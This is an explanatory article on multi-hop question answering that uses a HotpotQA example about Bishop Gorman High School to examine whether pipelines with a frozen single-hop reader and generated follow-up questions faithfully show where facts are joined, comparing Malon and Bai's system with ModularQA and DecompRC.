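# Answering multi-hop questions in visible steps, and the role of a frozen single-hop reader

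## Multi-hop questions and what it means to see the reasoning

Answering a multi-hop question requires joining two or more facts, usually from different texts. Computer systems have long answered questions by finding the one sentence that holds the answer, but a multi-hop question usually has no such sentence. The system has to find one fact, use it to determine what to look for next, and search again. Some systems do this in steps that a person can read, for instance by writing a simpler follow-up question after each fact and passing the last question to a module that answers only simple questions. These steps are meant to explain the answer, but whether they do depends on which part of the system joined the facts.

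One question will serve as the example throughout. In which Nevada city is the high school where Randall Cunningham II was a multi-sport athlete? It comes from a dataset that Yang, Qi and colleagues introduced in *HotpotQA* (2018), and Malon and Bai (2020), in *Generating Followup Questions for Interpretable Multi-hop Question Answering*, used it to illustrate their system. Two facts settle it:

1. Cunningham, a high jumper and quarterback, attended Bishop Gorman High School.
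2. Bishop Gorman High School is in Summerlin.

The answer is Summerlin. The school, which the question never names, is the bridge entity, meaning the person, place or thing that the first fact identifies and the second fact is about.

*A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2022) defines the task formally. Let q be the question and C the available texts. The system must return an answer a if C contains a set P of at least two texts that together entail that a answers q. Otherwise, it must report that it found no answer. A reasoning chain is an ordering of P in which each text leads to the next and the last leads to a. Each step in the chain is a hop. In the example, P holds two paragraphs, and the chain runs from Cunningham to the school to Summerlin.

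### Why bridge questions need a second search

Some multi-hop questions have a different shape. Answering a comparison question means comparing two things, such as the rock bands in "Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members?" The answer to an intersection question is the one thing that has several given properties, as in "Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed 'The Cobra'?" When Yang and colleagues sorted 100 of their questions by hand, 42 required the system to identify a bridge entity and then answer a question about it, 27 were comparisons and 15 were intersections. Of the remaining 16, eight followed rarer multi-hop patterns, six needed only one paragraph and two had no answer in the text.

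The difference matters for search. A system can look up LostAlone and Guster immediately because the question names both. It can also search for Pirates players and for the nickname without learning anything first. But the Cunningham question doesn't mention Bishop Gorman, so the system has to read about Cunningham before it can write a query that names the school.

Scores bear this out. Yang and colleagues tested one system twice, first with the right paragraphs already on hand and then with a single search over Wikipedia. On comparison questions its F1, a score out of 100 explained below, slipped from 55.05 to 50.70. On questions written around a bridge entity it fell from 59.09 to 30.42. (That second group also takes in the intersection questions, which the dataset does not label separately, so the fall for true bridge questions may well be steeper.)

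Retrieving more paragraphs with the same query helps little. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) describe a question about the former name of an animal that a Congolese reserve protects. The animal is the bonobo, but the question does not name it, and their search missed the paragraph about bonobos. Across the dataset, raising the number of retrieved paragraphs from 10 to 500 increased their system's F1 only from 38.40 to 39.12. Adding the paragraphs that the search should have found raised it to 53.12.

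### Two datasets

HotpotQA contains 112,779 questions. To collect the bridge questions, Yang and colleagues took pairs of Wikipedia articles in which the opening paragraph of one links to the other, showed both opening paragraphs to crowd workers, and asked them to write a question that needed both. The workers also marked the sentences that determine the answer, called "supporting facts". The dataset has two settings. In the distractor setting, a system receives ten paragraphs per question: the two "gold" paragraphs that the worker saw, and eight distractors that a search engine picked for their similarity to the question but that don't help to answer it. In the full wiki setting, the system must search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them.

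Researchers still use HotpotQA. *KGCaRe* (2026) reports results on 500 of its questions, and *GrepSeek* (2026) uses it as one of the tests for a trained search agent. The dataset has known weaknesses, mainly that many of its questions can be answered without combining separate pieces of information.

The second dataset, SQuAD 2.0, is single-hop, meaning that each question goes with one paragraph. The original SQuAD had about 108,000 questions, all answerable, so a system could do well by picking whatever phrase looked most related to the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer, though it does contain a tempting wrong answer to each. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, and then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. When asked what the 1937 treaty was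 called, a good system returns no answer rather than the name of the 1940 act.

The best system in that first study reached an F1 of 66.3, compared with 89.5 for people and 48.9 for a system that never answers. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the best score soon passed the human level, in March 2019, and was 93.01 in 2020.

The ability to return no answer is useful in a chain of steps. Malon and Bai trained a module on SQuAD 2.0 and gave it the paragraph about Bishop Gorman High School from the running example. It returned no answer to the original question about Cunningham, which can't be answered from that paragraph alone. The same paragraph was enough to answer "where is bishop gorman high school located?", and the module returned "Summerlin, Nevada".

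### How the scores work

The reference answer is "Summerlin", so was "Summerlin, Nevada" right? The two usual scores disagree. *SQuAD* (2016) is the source of both definitions. Exact match, or EM, is 1 if the answer is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise, leaving aside punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives credit for overlapping words. It combines precision, the share of the system's words that appear in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the system's answer:

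F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

"Summerlin, Nevada" has two words, one of which is in the reference, so precision is 1/2. The reference's only word appears in the answer, so recall is 1. F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67, while EM is 0. Papers average both scores over all questions and usually report them on a 0–100 scale. On an unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 question, an empty answer scores 1 on both metrics and any other answer scores 0.

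Both scores measure agreement with the reference, which is not quite the same as correctness. Bishop Gorman's street address is in Las Vegas, and Summerlin is a planned community there, but a system that answered "Las Vegas" instead of "Summerlin" would score zero on both. People lose points this way too. In the original SQuAD study, one person's answers scored only 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1 against other people's, mostly because one person had included a word or two that another left out.

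### Retrievers, readers and freezing

Most systems divide the work between a retriever, which takes a query and returns passages, and a reader, which takes a question and text and returns an answer. A simple retriever ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Readers are neural networks. Min and colleagues built one that takes the question and one paragraph as a single string of words and scores four outcomes: the answer is a phrase in the paragraph, it is "yes", it is "no", or the paragraph does not contain it. If the phrase outcome scores highest, the network also marks where the phrase begins and ends.

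Mavi and colleagues write the division of labor between a retriever g and a reader h as f(q, C) = h(q, g(q, C)). The reader receives the original question and all the relevant texts at once, so any joining of facts happens inside h, where nobody can read it. With a follow-up question, h instead receives "where is bishop gorman high school located?" and the school's paragraph, and the link to Cunningham has already been made outside h.

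A reader acquires its abilities by training. Its behavior depends on millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In training, the reader answers a small batch of questions, and a formula, the loss, measures how far its outputs are from the reference answers. Calculus then gives the gradient, which indicates for each parameter whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. The training program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

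new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

Then it takes the next batch. An early SQuAD reader, in *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer* (2016), learned from batches of thirty.

Where several modules work in a row, the training program can update all of them together to improve the final answer, which is called joint training. It can also freeze a module, leaving its parameters unchanged while the module continues to produce outputs. The same early reader used freezing on a small scale. Its word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) kept their initial values while the rest of the network was trained.

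Freezing a module guarantees only that it will keep processing a given input the same way while the modules around it are trained. It doesn't remove abilities the module already had. A reader that could join two facts before the freeze can still join them afterwards, so the training before the freeze matters as much as the freeze itself.

### What a system can display

"Showing the reasoning" can mean showing the premises, which are the retrieved sentences or paragraphs offered as evidence; the order in which the system used them; or the inference that joins them. In the running example, the premises are the two paragraphs, and the system uses the one about Cunningham before the one about the school. The inference is that both paragraphs refer to the same school, so the location given in the second answers the question.

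Real systems differ in how much of this reasoning they show. *L-CiteEval* (2024) prints a language model's reply to a question about where the quarterback on the cover of the video game Madden NFL 06 played college basketball. The reply names Donovan McNabb and Syracuse University and cites one passage. It gives a premise and mentions the bridge entity, McNabb, but doesn't show which step led to which. A search agent's log in *MemPO* (2026) does show the order. The agent first searches for the artist behind the album "Father of Asahd", finds DJ Khaled, and then searches for his high school. A sample answer in *Large Language Models Still Face Challenges in Multi-Hop Reasoning with External Knowledge* (2024) shows the most reasoning of the three. The question is the 2010 population of the city where an arena called Boyle's Thirty Acres stood. The answer states the joining step in words, citing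 one passage for the arena's being in Jersey City and another for Jersey City's population of 247,597.

*F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) describes HotpotQA's explanations as selections of sentences. They have no order and no step that joins them. Even with explanations this simple, systems can get the answer right and the sentences wrong. The system that Yang and colleagues tested in the distractor setting matched the reference answer exactly on 44.44% of the development questions, but it matched both the answer and the full set of supporting sentences on only 11.56%. One component extracts the answer and another marks the supporting sentences. They share their lower layers, but the first can take its answer from a sentence that the second has not marked.

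### Plausible and faithful explanations

A system can mark exactly the right sentences without showing how it got to Summerlin. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that are often confused. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and it can have either quality without the other. Their example is a model with an extra component that learned from human-written explanations to produce a justification for each decision. These justifications may be convincing, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the model made the decision. The danger is greatest when someone relies on the explanation, such as a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasons.

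Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should use neither human ratings of explanations nor human-made reference labels, since both measure whether the model did what people expect. HotpotQA's supporting-fact score compares the sentences a system picks with human-made labels. A high score therefore means that the system picks the sentences a person would cite, which is useful evidence of plausibility but not of faithfulness.

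A model can also show the right passages without having combined them. Lecture slides from UT Austin use a HotpotQA question about the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. One document connects the family to the Oberoi Group, and the other places the Group's head office in Delhi. A model can pick Delhi without using the Group as a link, because the second document shares so many words with the question. Similarly, if only one of ten paragraphs mentioned a high school in a Nevada city, a reader could return Summerlin without using the fact about Cunningham, and both paragraphs might still appear on the screen as its evidence.

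Erasure, one of the existing methods Jacovi and Goldberg list, tests such a display by deleting a supposedly important part of the input and checking whether the output changes. If the reader still answers Summerlin without the Cunningham paragraph, it did not need that premise. If the answer changes, the reader depended on the paragraph, though perhaps only on a stray word in it. Such tests are better at refuting faithfulness than at proving it. Partly for that reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want to replace the yes-or-no verdict with a measure of how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and inputs.

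They also warn that a system's design does not prove it is "inherently interpretable", and that this claim needs the same tests as any other. This applies directly to systems that answer through follow-up questions. Such a system displays a question about Bishop Gorman High School and then an answer to it, which looks like reasoning. But the display is faithful only if the reader took its answer from that question and that paragraph, without any steps that aren't shown.

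## How the follow-up-question pipeline works and why its reader is frozen

Malon and Bai answer a bridge question by turning it into a question that a single passage can answer. Their pipeline has four modules, which pass each other only text and labels. The retriever finds premises. The controller labels each premise irrelevant, intermediate or final, where "final" means the premise is enough to answer the current question. The follow-up generator writes a new question from the current question and an intermediate premise. The reader takes a question and a final premise and returns a phrase from the premise.

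### One question through the loop

The Cunningham question goes through the loop twice:

1. The retriever takes the original question and returns some premises, including the paragraph about Cunningham.
2. The controller receives the question paired with each premise. It labels the Cunningham paragraph intermediate, because the paragraph names the school but doesn't say where it is.
3. The generator receives the question and that paragraph and writes "where is bishop gorman high school located?"
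4. The follow-up question goes to the retriever as if a user had typed it. This time the results include the school's paragraph, which the controller labels final.
5. The reader receives the follow-up question and the school's paragraph and returns "Summerlin, Nevada".

A question that one paragraph can answer would get a final label on the first pass and go straight to the reader. A question with more hops would take more passes, although Malon and Bai evaluated only two-hop bridge questions from HotpotQA.

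In the second pass, the reader receives neither the original question nor the Cunningham paragraph, so the follow-up question has to include anything the reader needs from the first pass. Making the follow-up a complete question also helps the search, because it is as specific a query about Bishop Gorman as the original question was about Cunningham.

It can also lose information. The follow-up above drops the condition that the answer is a city in Nevada. That does no harm here, but it can elsewhere. *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* (Min, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) reports this problem with DecompRC, a system that splits a question into simpler ones by copying pieces of it. One question asks which animal races every year for a national title as part of a post-season college football game. The first simple question asks for the game, and several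 games in the paragraphs fit. Only one of them includes an animal race, but the simple question leaves out the race, so nobody could tell from it which game is the right one.

### What a follow-up question has to achieve

Let Q₁ be the original question, P₁ the first premise, P₂ the second premise and A the reference answer. The generator produces a follow-up Q₂ from Q₁ and P₁, without access to P₂ or A. Malon and Bai want Q₂ to meet three conditions:

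Reader(Q₂, P₂) = A

Controller(Q₂, P₂) = final

Controller(Q₂, P) = irrelevant, for every premise P other than P₂

In words, the reader must get the right answer from the second premise, the controller must recognize that premise as sufficient, and the controller must reject all the others. "When did Bishop Gorman High School open?" fails the first condition because the answer would be a date. "Where is the high school located?" might pass it, since the school's paragraph gives only one location. But if another premise describes a different high school, the controller could reasonably label that premise final too, which would violate the third condition. The controller must also reject P₁, the paragraph about Cunningham, because it no longer helps once the question is about the school's location.

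All three conditions concern the outputs of modules. None requires Q₂ to be a sentence that a person could follow, or even a question.

### Where the training data comes from

HotpotQA supplies the original questions, the answers and the supporting facts, but its crowd workers never wrote the questions in between. Malon and Bai fill this gap with a question generator that Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2018), in *Paragraph-level Neural Question Generation with Maxout Pointer and Gated Self-attention Networks*, designed to run SQuAD in reverse. The network takes a paragraph P with the answer A marked in it and returns the most probable question:

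Q = argmax Prob(Q | P, A)

The mark is a tag on each word that shows whether the word belongs to the answer. Zhao and colleagues scored the generated questions with BLEU 4, which measures overlap with human-written questions in runs of up to four words. With whole paragraphs as input, adding the tags to an otherwise identical network raised the score from 4.80 to 11.46. Their full design reached 16.38.

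If "Summerlin" is marked in the school's paragraph, such a network can generate a question about where the school is. Malon and Bai use its questions as the reference follow-ups. These are "weak" labels because a machine generated them and some are wrong. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the generated question, "when was the victoria and albert museum founded ?", matches the human question word for word. In another, the passage says that Walt Disney wanted the broadcaster ABC to invest $500,000, but the network generates "how much money did walt wanted to invest in 1953 ?", which is ungrammatical and makes Disney the investor instead of ABC.

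Another source of noise is that the label comes from the answer and its supporting facts, while the follow-up generator has to work from Q₁ and P₁. A label might identify the school by a detail that appears only in the school's paragraph, which no generator could derive from the paragraph about Cunningham.

The follow-up generator itself is a pointer-generator network, a design from *Get To The Point* (2017), a paper on summarizing text. It writes one word at a time and can either choose the word from a fixed vocabulary or copy it from the input. A number between 0 and 1, p_gen, sets the balance:

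P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × (attention on the places where w occurs in the input)

Attention is a set of weights over the input words that adds up to 1. Suppose "gorman" is too rare to be in the vocabulary, so its P_vocab is 0. If p_gen is 0.2 and the network puts 0.7 of its attention on "gorman" in the Cunningham paragraph, the word still gets a probability of (1 − 0.2) × 0.7 = 0.56. A follow-up generator must be able to copy words from its input because the name of the bridge entity is often rare and always has to come from the premise.

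In training, the network receives Q₁ and P₁ and learns to assign more probability to the words of the weak label. The controller is trained separately on triples of a question, a premise and the correct label. In the running example, the original question with the Cunningham paragraph would be labeled "intermediate", and the follow-up with the school's paragraph would be labeled "final". The reader is trained on SQuAD 2.0, and its parameters then stay fixed.

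### Why the reader's loss does not reach the generator

Training the question generator by imitation is indirect. Q₂ is meant to get the right answer from the reader, so it would be more direct to adjust the generator to lower the reader's loss. This is difficult because the generator outputs discrete words, and the gradient of the loss can't pass back through them.

Suppose the generator has written "where is bishop" and gives "gorman" a probability of 0.56 and "high" a probability of 0.30 as the next word. Decoding, the step that turns probabilities into text, picks "gorman". If a slight change to one of the generator's parameters raises 0.56 to 0.57, decoding still picks "gorman", the reader receives the same question, and its loss doesn't change. The gradient is therefore zero, and the update rule leaves the parameter unchanged. With a larger change, "high" would overtake "gorman" and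 the loss would jump, but the gradient is undefined at the jump. Malon and Bai's decoded question is therefore not differentiable, so ordinary gradient training can't use the reader's loss to update the generator.

*Learning to Answer by Learning to Ask* (Klein and Nabi, 2019) trains a question-writing model without passing a gradient through the written question. Klein and Nabi pair GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with BERT, a Google language model that they trained as a SQuAD reader. GPT-2 writes a question for a marked answer, and BERT tries to answer it. When BERT gets it wrong, the training program updates GPT-2 on that example with GPT-2's own language-model loss. BERT's mistakes thus determine which examples GPT-2 is trained on.

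The reader could still be trained, since a follow-up question is ordinary input to it and the loss has a gradient with respect to its parameters. Malon and Bai chose to freeze it because of what a trainable reader could learn to do if the generator wrote poor questions.

### The pasted question

Imagine a generator that copies the original question and adds the first premise to the end. On the running example its "follow-up" would be:

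> In which Nevada city is the high school where Randall Cunningham II was a multi-sport athlete? Cunningham, a high jumper and quarterback, attended Bishop Gorman High School.

The reader receives this string and the school's paragraph, so it has the original question and both facts needed to answer it. If it can combine the facts, it returns Summerlin, the same answer as before. The other two conditions can also hold, because the school's paragraph is enough to answer the pasted question and the distractors are not.

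The log would show the Cunningham paragraph, the pasted string, the school's paragraph and the answer. A person could work out the connection from these, but they could do the same from the two paragraphs alone. The log would not show the step that replaces "the high school where Randall Cunningham II was a multi-sport athlete" with "Bishop Gorman High School", because that step would have happened inside the reader. The extra module in front of the reader would only have copied text.

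A pointer-generator network could easily behave this way by keeping p_gen near 0 and moving its attention along the input one word at a time. Joint training for the best final answer could even favor this behavior, because the generator would have almost nothing to learn and the reader could improve until it handled the joining alone, perhaps with excellent answers.

To prevent this solution, Malon and Bai first train the reader on single-hop questions only, then freeze it while the other modules learn. If this reader cannot handle the pasted string, the generator has to write a real single-hop question to get the right answer, and the joining has to happen before the reader, where its result is visible.

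In Malon and Bai's system, however, the generator writes readable follow-ups because its training targets are questions, produced by a network that learned from questions people wrote. The reader's loss never reaches the generator, so the generator would write the same words whether or not the reader was frozen. Freezing would shape the follow-ups only if training rewarded the generator for the reader's answers.

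### Three safeguards that can come apart

Three restrictions keep the reader from joining the hops itself: it was trained on single-hop questions, its weights are frozen, and the interface limits what it receives.

Single-hop training determines only the reader's initial abilities. A reader newly trained on SQuAD has not been trained on questions that span two articles, and it may well fail on the pasted string. But if its training continues on pasted strings and their correct answers, it gets the multi-hop training it lacked.

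Freezing the reader doesn't remove any ability it already has to join facts, but it does stop the reader from adapting to strange inputs. Suppose the generator often leaves out the school's name and writes only "where is located?". An unfrozen reader could learn to treat that string as "return the main place name in this paragraph", which would give correct answers but a useless log. A frozen reader can't learn this, though it may happen to respond correctly to the string anyway.

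Even a skilled, trainable reader cannot combine retrieved facts that it does not receive, so a narrow interface can keep it from combining them without freezing it. But the generator writes the question, which is half of the reader's input, and can paste a premise into it. The interface also doesn't stop the reader from using facts already stored in its parameters, which matters more for large language models than for a small SQuAD reader.

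The reasons for using a safeguard also vary. Klein and Nabi keep their reader fixed too, but they were not trying to make any reasoning visible. They note that they could easily have updated BERT along with GPT-2, but decided against it because this "increases the risk of drift and unstable behaviour" during training. So a frozen reader doesn't show that a system's designers wanted to protect an explanation, or that they checked whether there was one.

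Malon's later work keeps only some of the safeguards. *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (Malon, 2024) describes a fact-checking system that searches the web, answers a question about a claim, and then writes the next question based on what is still missing. OpenAI's GPT-4o answers the questions. Malon does not train it, so its parameters are fixed, but it is a general-purpose model that is not restricted to single-hop questions. Its input for each answer is still narrow, usually one question and a window of five sentences from one web page, along with details such as the page's title and date.

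GPT-4o reaches the verdict in a single step, using the claim and all the questions and answers together. When Malon instead kept the early verdict from the question-writing step, accuracy on 200 claims fell from 75.0% to 70.5%, a difference of nine claims. The sample is small, but the result shows why a designer might want a final module that receives all of this information. A person can still read each answer that went into the verdict, but can't see how the model weighed them.

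### Where the argument is weak

The case for a frozen single-hop reader assumes that such a reader cannot join facts, which SQuAD doesn't quite guarantee. Rajpurkar and colleagues labeled 192 SQuAD questions by hand and found that 13.6% required a system to combine several sentences. One asks what collection the theater galleries of London's Victoria and Albert Museum hold. The paragraph names the galleries in one sentence and says in another that "they" hold the national collection of material about live performance, so a reader has to connect the two sentences to answer this "single-hop" question.

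Answering the pasted string may require little more than that. *MultiQA* (Talmor and Berant, 2019) describes a BERT reader that takes the question and the passage as one sequence of words with a marker between them. Every word can influence how the network processes every other word, on either side of the marker. The pasted string contains "Bishop Gorman High School", and its answer should be a city. Ordinary SQuAD training teaches a reader to find a name from the question in the passage and return a nearby phrase of the right type, and that alone could lead it to Summerlin here.

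Talmor and Berant also measured how far such training carries over. They trained a BERT reader on 75,000 single-hop questions from SQuAD and tested it on HotpotQA, using paragraphs from a search engine. It reached an EM of 11.8, about half the 24.2 reached by the same kind of reader trained on HotpotQA itself. We can't conclude that it joined facts half as often, because some of its answers surely needed only one paragraph, and part of the gap may come from differences in how the two datasets phrase their questions. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a reader trained on single-hop questions can't answer multi-hop ones.

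A separate problem is that shortcuts can let a reader answer correctly even when the facts haven't been joined. DecompRC's reader was trained only on SQuAD and the easy, single-hop part of HotpotQA, and it processes each paragraph separately, so it cannot combine two of them. When Min and colleagues gave a reader of this kind the original questions, it still scored 62.77 F1 on HotpotQA's bridge questions, compared with 69.41 for the same network trained on the whole dataset. If a reader can answer the original question correctly from one paragraph, a correct answer after a follow-up question is weak evidence that the follow-up mattered.

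A fixed reader may also answer correctly when given strings that no person would understand. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) kept deleting the least important word from questions that a SQuAD reader had answered, as long as its answer stayed the same. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on ?" shrank to "did". The reader still returned "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The shortened questions averaged 2.27 words. People given the shortened questions had an F1 of 31.72, compared with 80.58 for people given the full ones.

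Another of their examples is closer to the problem of bridge entities. A paragraph gives the places where the Panthers and the Broncos practiced before the Super Bowl, and the question is about the Broncos. "Broncos" is the first word removed from the question. After that, the question could be about either team, but the reader still gives the Broncos' practice site. Similarly, a log could show a follow-up question that names Bishop Gorman High School even if the reader doesn't use the name and just returns the only location in the paragraph.

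These results have limits. Feng and colleagues used an older reader, trained on the original SQuAD. Malon and Bai's reader was also trained on the unanswerable questions that Rajpurkar and colleagues added, so it might reject "did". Further training helped Feng and colleagues' reader too. When they trained it to be less certain about shortened questions, the average minimum length rose to 4.97 words with no loss of accuracy. Their deletion procedure also searches for strings that keep the answer, which a generator that only imitates natural questions does not do.

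Some designers even want a reader that tolerates badly formed questions. DecompRC makes its simple questions by cutting and lightly editing the original, which produces text like "ANS headquartered in what city?", where the first answer replaces "ANS". To prepare the reader for this, Min and colleagues damaged its training questions by randomly dropping words with a probability of 5% and sometimes replacing the question word with "the". This makes sense for accuracy, but it weakens the idea that a frozen reader requires a well-formed question.

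If none of these things goes wrong and the reader answers only the question it is given, the generator, which is also a neural network, does the joining. A person can check the result by comparing "bishop gorman high school" with the Cunningham paragraph, which is an improvement over the pasted string. But the text does not show how the generator arrived at the name. Cunningham also competed for the University of Southern California, and if the premise mentions both institutions, the generator has to choose between them. It might connect "high school" in the question with "High School" in the premise, or it might have learned to copy whichever name comes last, and either process could produce the same follow-up.

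The controller is even harder to inspect because it outputs only one of three labels. To label the Cunningham paragraph "intermediate", it has to detect that the paragraph identifies the school but not the location. That is a good part of the reasoning, but the log contains only the label.

Results from Malon's later system suggest how much the pipeline depends on the question writer. A small network that imitated human-written questions did well at the first question about a claim, which was usually a simple rewording. When the same kind of network also wrote the later questions, the system scored 0.370 for correct verdicts with adequate evidence, compared with 0.495 when GPT-4o wrote them. Malon suspects that the later questions require deeper reasoning than the small network can manage. Restricting the reader moves this reasoning to an earlier module but doesn't make it easier to inspect.

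Malon and Bai report no comparison with an unfrozen reader, so their results don't show the effect of freezing separately from the effects of imitation and the interface. The comparison could be made without a gradient through text, by continuing to train one copy of the reader on the generated follow-ups and their correct answers while another stayed frozen. Both could then answer the original follow-ups, versions with the bridge entity deleted, and pasted strings. If only the trained copy improved on the deleted and pasted versions, freezing would have blocked the intended adaptation. If the frozen reader already answered those versions well, the protection would have to come from something other than freezing.

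## What systems that answer through sub-questions score and show

Malon and Bai's scores, like those of later systems, still offer clues about where the joining happens. To interpret them, it helps to know what the final reader receives, whether it was trained on multi-hop questions, and whether the system can answer without using the steps.

### How often a follow-up question helped

Malon and Bai tested their pipeline on 3,214 HotpotQA bridge questions, each with exactly two supporting facts and with the answer in only one of them. They first replaced the controller with an oracle, so that the generator always received the correct first premise and the reader always received the correct second premise. With search errors out of the way, the scores depend only on the questions and the reader:

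| Question given to the reader | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The follow-up | 14.7 | 19.0 |
| The original question | 27.6 | 34.9 |
| The original, then the follow-up if the reader returns no answer | 34.7 | 43.8 |

The reader scored far higher on the original question than on the follow-up, even though it had only the second premise. It returned no answer to the Cunningham question, but on 27.6% of the questions, nearly 900 of them, it gave exactly the reference answer without receiving the first fact. Many of these "multi-hop" questions therefore need only one paragraph, at least when the reader is given no others.

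The follow-ups raised F1 from 34.9 to 43.8. An empty answer scores zero here, so the whole gain comes from follow-ups that the reader answered after returning nothing for the original question. Exact matches rose by 7.1 points, or about 230 questions, and in these cases the pipeline worked as intended. However, more than half of the follow-ups' own F1 of 19.0 (10.1 points) came from questions to which the reader had already given some answer.

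One success is a question about the birth year of the woman who created the sitcom "The Nanny" with Peter Marc Jacobson, her husband at the time. The generator wrote "what year was fran drescher born in?" and the reader correctly returned 1957. When the reader received the original question with the same paragraph, it returned 1993. The combined rule in the last row of the table gets this question wrong because any answer to the original question takes precedence.

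The system fails on a question about the end date of the civil war in which the Bolsheviks defeated Alexander Kerensky. The reference answer is October 1922. The generator wrote the follow-up "what was the name of the russian civil war?" and the reader returned "The Russian Civil War". The follow-up has the right bridge entity but is about the war's name instead of its end date. Anyone who reads the log can find this mistake without knowing how the networks work, which is an advantage of the design.

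In the full system, the controller had to pick the premises from HotpotQA's ten paragraphs. F1 was 21.5 with one pass and 25.4 with two, and the second pass added about 100 exact answers. Even here, many answers involve no follow-up question. The loop stops as soon as the reader returns an answer on the first pass, and the controller's training encourages this. Malon and Bai labeled the pair of original question and second premise "final" whenever the reader could get at least part of the answer from it. The log of such an answer accurately shows the one question and one paragraph that the reader received, but it contains no step that combines facts from different paragraphs.

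### Sub-questions written for a fixed reader

The reader's answers had no effect on how Malon and Bai's generator learned to write. Khot, Khashabi and colleagues (2020), in *Text Modular Networks*, used a fixed reader to select the training questions. Their system, ModularQA, sends sub-questions to two existing modules. One is a reader trained only on SQuAD 2.0. The other is a small calculator program that can find the difference between two numbers or dates, subtract a percentage from 100, or compare two values. A next-question generator writes the sub-questions one at a time and chooses the module for each. With Q as the original question, each step is:

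(module tᵢ, sub-question qᵢ) = Generator(Q, q₁, a₁, …, qᵢ₋₁, aᵢ₋₁)

aᵢ = the answer of module tᵢ to qᵢ

The loop ends when the generator produces an end marker, and the last answer becomes the system's answer.

No one had written sub-questions for these datasets in a form that suited the two modules, so Khot and colleagues built training examples from indirect clues, a method known as distant supervision. One HotpotQA question asks for the nationality of the animator who directed "Little Big Girl", an episode of "The Simpsons". The construction goes as follows:

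1. A rule finds the bridge entity. The answer, "American", is in the paragraph about Raymond S. Persi, and the other paragraph mentions Persi, so his name becomes the intermediate answer.
2. A network trained to write SQuAD questions receives each paragraph, the answer to aim for, and some words from the original question. It writes "Who directed 'Little Big Girl'?" and "What nationality was Raymond S?"
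3. The SQuAD reader tries to answer several such candidates, and the program discards those that don't lead it to the expected answer.
4. The program also drops chains that stray too far from the original wording or never use an intermediate answer. The rest become training data for the next-question generator.

Khot and colleagues write sub-questions in the "language" of an existing model, meaning that the sub-questions resemble the ones the reader learned from and that the reader has already answered them correctly. The rules found clues for 89% of the multi-hop questions and complete chains to the right answer for 50%.

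ModularQA's sub-questions can also contain words that the original question lacks. One question in DROP, a dataset of questions that require arithmetic or comparison over a paragraph, is how many years it took the services sector to rebound. ModularQA learned to generate one sub-question about when the sector rebounded (2003) and another about when it "start[ed] to take a dip" (2002), and then to send both years to the calculator. DecompRC could not have built the second sub-question from pieces of the original question.

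ModularQA also leaves less room for hidden joining than Malon and Bai's pipeline. Its generator never receives the paragraphs, so it has to get the bridge entity from the reader's answer, which the log displays. The reader, for its part, processes each HotpotQA paragraph separately, and the program keeps the most probable answer. No network in the loop receives both texts at once. A person can therefore trace Persi's name to the sub-question that produced it, whereas Malon and Bai's log doesn't show how the generator settled on Bishop Gorman. (Networks trained on large amounts of text might still supply a name from memory.)

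The log does leave out one important decision. ModularQA samples several sub-questions at each step, which produces many chains, and a learned scorer has most of the say in which one wins:

score = (new words in the chain / words in the original question) + 10 × (estimated probability that the chain is wrong)

The chain with the lowest score supplies the answer. The score comes from a classifier that Khot and colleagues trained to tell chains with correct final answers from the rest. Without the classifier, F1 on HotpotQA fell from 61.8 to 57.5. When the system took the most likely sub-question at each step instead of searching, F1 fell to 42.4. Much of the performance therefore depends on the search, but the user sees only the winning chain. Because the classifier learned from final answers, it may give the best score to a chain with faulty steps and a likely-looking answer. Khot and colleagues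 examined 30 wrong answers on DROP. Bad decompositions caused 16 of them, and the most common reason was that the classifier ranked an incorrect chain first.

### What the narrow interface cost

In 2020, ModularQA scored 61.8 F1 on HotpotQA, behind DecompRC at 70.3 and Quark at 75.5. On bridge questions alone, the three systems scored 64.9, 72.1 and 78.1. Quark, which was trained on HotpotQA as a whole, is a "black-box" system, meaning it doesn't show intermediate steps.

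Part of this gap probably comes from shortcuts. DecompRC learned where to split questions by training on examples split by hand, and handwritten rules turn the pieces into sub-questions. But it can also answer a question in one step without splitting it, as it did on 79 of 253 questions for which ModularQA produced a chain. This option raises the score when one paragraph is enough to answer the question, as it often was in Malon and Bai's test.

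Neither of ModularQA's modules could return several answers or a yes-or-no answer, and 65% of the HotpotQA errors that Khot and colleagues analyzed involved a sub-question that needed one or the other. On the 253 questions, which were chosen to avoid such cases, ModularQA's F1 was within 2 points of DecompRC's. The 8.5-point gap on the whole dataset is therefore weak evidence of how much F1 drops when the final reader is kept from joining facts.

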